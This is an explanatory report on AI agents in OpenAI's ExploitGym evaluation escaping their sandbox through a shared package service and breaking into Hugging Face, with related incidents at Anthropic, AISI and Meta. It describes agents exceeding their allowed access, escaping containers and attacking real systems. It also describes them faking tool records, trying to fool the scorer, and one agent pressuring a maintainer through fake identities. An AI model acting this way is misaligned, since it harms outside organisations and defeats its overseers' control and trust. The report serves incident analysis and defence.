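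In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, as 898 tasks based on real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, an agent has to turn a particular flaw into a working attack and capture a *flag*, a secret string that proves the attack worked.

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python. It controlled the network separately from the container, so the rules could vary between sets of tasks. Some runs had no internet access, while others could fetch web pages through a controlled cache.

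Agents often need to install software, but OpenAI didn't want their containers contacting public package sites. It ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package manager made by the company JFrog, which downloaded packages and passed them on:

```
agent's container → package service → public package sites
agent's container → internet (blocked)
```

This reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested the sandbox before the incident.

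### From the first note to the report

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, but the evaluation continues |
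| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI discovers the takeover and shuts the service down |
| July 7 | Evaluations resume with a rebuilt service |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
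| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

### A shared service with internet access

The containers had no direct connection to the internet, but the package service needed one to download packages. The design was safe only if agents couldn't make the service do anything else. Lisichkin's escapes through Docker relied on the same weakness. Stronger container isolation wouldn't have closed this route, because the agents used a connection that OpenAI had deliberately left open.

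OpenAI also gave many runs the same credential for the package service. The agents used it to leave files for one another, which didn't require exploiting any flaw. In June they found a flaw that let them gain administrator access with this ordinary credential.

After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. Within two days of the rebuild, agents had found another route to the internet and a way to leave messages without the credential. The responders had dealt with the problems they knew about, but every run could still reach a shared service with internet access.

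#### Runs that could talk to each other

OpenAI meant to isolate most of these runs from one another, but giving each run a fresh container wasn't enough, because the notes stayed in the package service after the containers were gone. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left there and used them to regain administrator access.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging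 Face.

The message board made the agents more capable as a group than any of them was alone, because once one agent found a password or a flaw, hundreds of others could use it. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of completing their task, because the results would help the rest. A security review that considers only what one agent can do in one container would miss this.

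Messages also changed what agents were willing to do. One agent noted that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused before running code on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the post as authorization, although no person had approved anything. The exchange resembles a prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent working toward a similar goal. A few agents read the board and declined to take part.

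### Alerts that didn't stop the evaluation

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

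That decision is easier to understand given that this was a hacking test. Agents in such a test are roughly meant to scan networks and try to break into things, so an alert about it can look like a sign that the test is working. The responders had to determine whether the agents were attacking the right target, which a tool that detects attacks can't determine by itself.

On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the package service. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, even though other employees had seen it in May and June. Two days later, the evaluations started again.

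Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion into its systems, and it announced the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attackers had reached any of its data. The July 19 alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and didn't point to Hugging Face. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, so the companies realized they might be investigating the same incident. They might have taken much longer to make that connection if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13.

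Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, but the models refused because the log was full of real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own servers.

### Tasks that no model had solved

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dividing each group's share of the discussion by its number of tasks gives:

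(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This is strong evidence that agents looked for a way out when they were stuck, though it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the difficulty itself. An agent that can't solve its task also works for longer, which gives it more time to find the message board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, and it had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow.

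The first signs in May also came from tasks that agents couldn't complete. One training task depended on files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. The May 12 note was a request for another missing file. OpenAI hadn't meant to set impossible tasks, but in such a large training run it couldn't catch every broken one.

Training then rewarded some agents for working around the problem. One agent had to set the time on a post on a test website, but the site had no control for this. The agent took administrator powers over its environment, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during part of the training of the research model behind most of the attack. That model had also trained while the first message board was active, so it had practice using one.

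OpenAI first saw the breach mainly as a security problem. By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* also attributed it to models that resort to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

### Where the outside investigators agree and differ

Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks led the agents to explore. They report an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that roughly 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% that no OpenAI model had solved. This difference may arise because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so a model could get credit for solving a task by some other route.

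The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes them as trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents had already worked out their flags, but after reading ExploitGym's paper they believed the scorer would reject any flag they hadn't captured in the intended way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show them how to fool the scorer.

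OpenAI describes much the same reasoning in its shorter summary, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. The agents were also wrong to think the scorer made that check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. Their motive still matters for prevention, because keeping answers off the internet wouldn't have deterred an agent that already had its answer and wanted to make it seem legitimate.

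The investigators and OpenAI differ more sharply over the agents' records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had successfully faked some of the recorded tool calls or their output. All the faking they found consisted of small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. The investigators and OpenAI agree that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people.

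The outside investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days on site and covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their account. They report that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They didn't assess the safeguards or the repairs, so the evidence on those comes from OpenAI alone.

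### Testing without the usual safeguards

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test because it wanted to measure the most a model could do, and a filter that blocks dangerous hacking would have hidden that. The agents also ran without the instructions OpenAI gives its products and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. In experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary, running the model with OpenAI's production software and instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

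These results suggest that a similar attack from an ordinary ChatGPT session is much less likely, but a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a large evaluation. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would have remained, and one of them could still have shared a working method with the others. An evaluator can't switch on every production safeguard without distorting the measurement. Monitoring is easier to keep because it can detect attacks on the wrong target without preventing the agent from attacking the intended one.

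### The repairs

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. The company required all workloads in the affected research environment to use microVMs and at first denied them any outbound network access. It cut off the package service and later removed it from the environment. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack.

Removing the package service did the most to close the route to Hugging Face. The microVMs address a different weakness. On July 19, agents had used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of its host machine. Each microVM has its own kernel, which should contain such an attack.

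Agents still need packages, and some research needs web pages. OpenAI no longer allows high-risk workloads any direct or indirect internet access, except through a cache when a particular workflow requires it. It can allow other research to use live web pages case by case. Every exception gives agents a service to attack, so OpenAI is also restricting or replacing the services that remain. It now limits network access at the sandbox and, independently, across the whole cluster, and it is adding controls to keep a compromised service from changing its own limits.

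#### Monitoring and the decision to stop

Before the breach, OpenAI used other models to monitor many of its agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model writes as it reasons. Those monitors weren't running on the ExploitGym evaluations. OpenAI now requires them for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack.

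The new rules for responding to alerts may matter as much as the monitors. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas the evaluation on June 27 continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers.

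The company is also changing its training to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This could reduce the number of agents that try to escape, but the sandbox still has to contain those that do.

### Incidents at other laboratories

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, among 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic found cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. It attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration. Through a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that built the tests, the test machines had internet access that neither company knew about. The prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

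Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to break out of anything, so Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, also due to misconfiguration, and judged the models more harshly. It found that they had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

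In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the main public site for Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found that a new monitor that reads chains of thought would have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. OpenAI's greater reliance on such monitors carries the same risk.

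The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI attributed the behavior partly to misconfiguration. In some runs, faulty prompts had made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

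Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had also exploited another company's systems during testing. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access.

Anthropic has since set rules for outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says these organizations should check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is none, so that the instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

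Evaluators should also confirm that each task has a solution. For a test like ExploitGym, this could mean dropping the tasks that nobody has solved. Those tasks cause the most trouble, but some may show whether a new model can do something earlier models couldn't.
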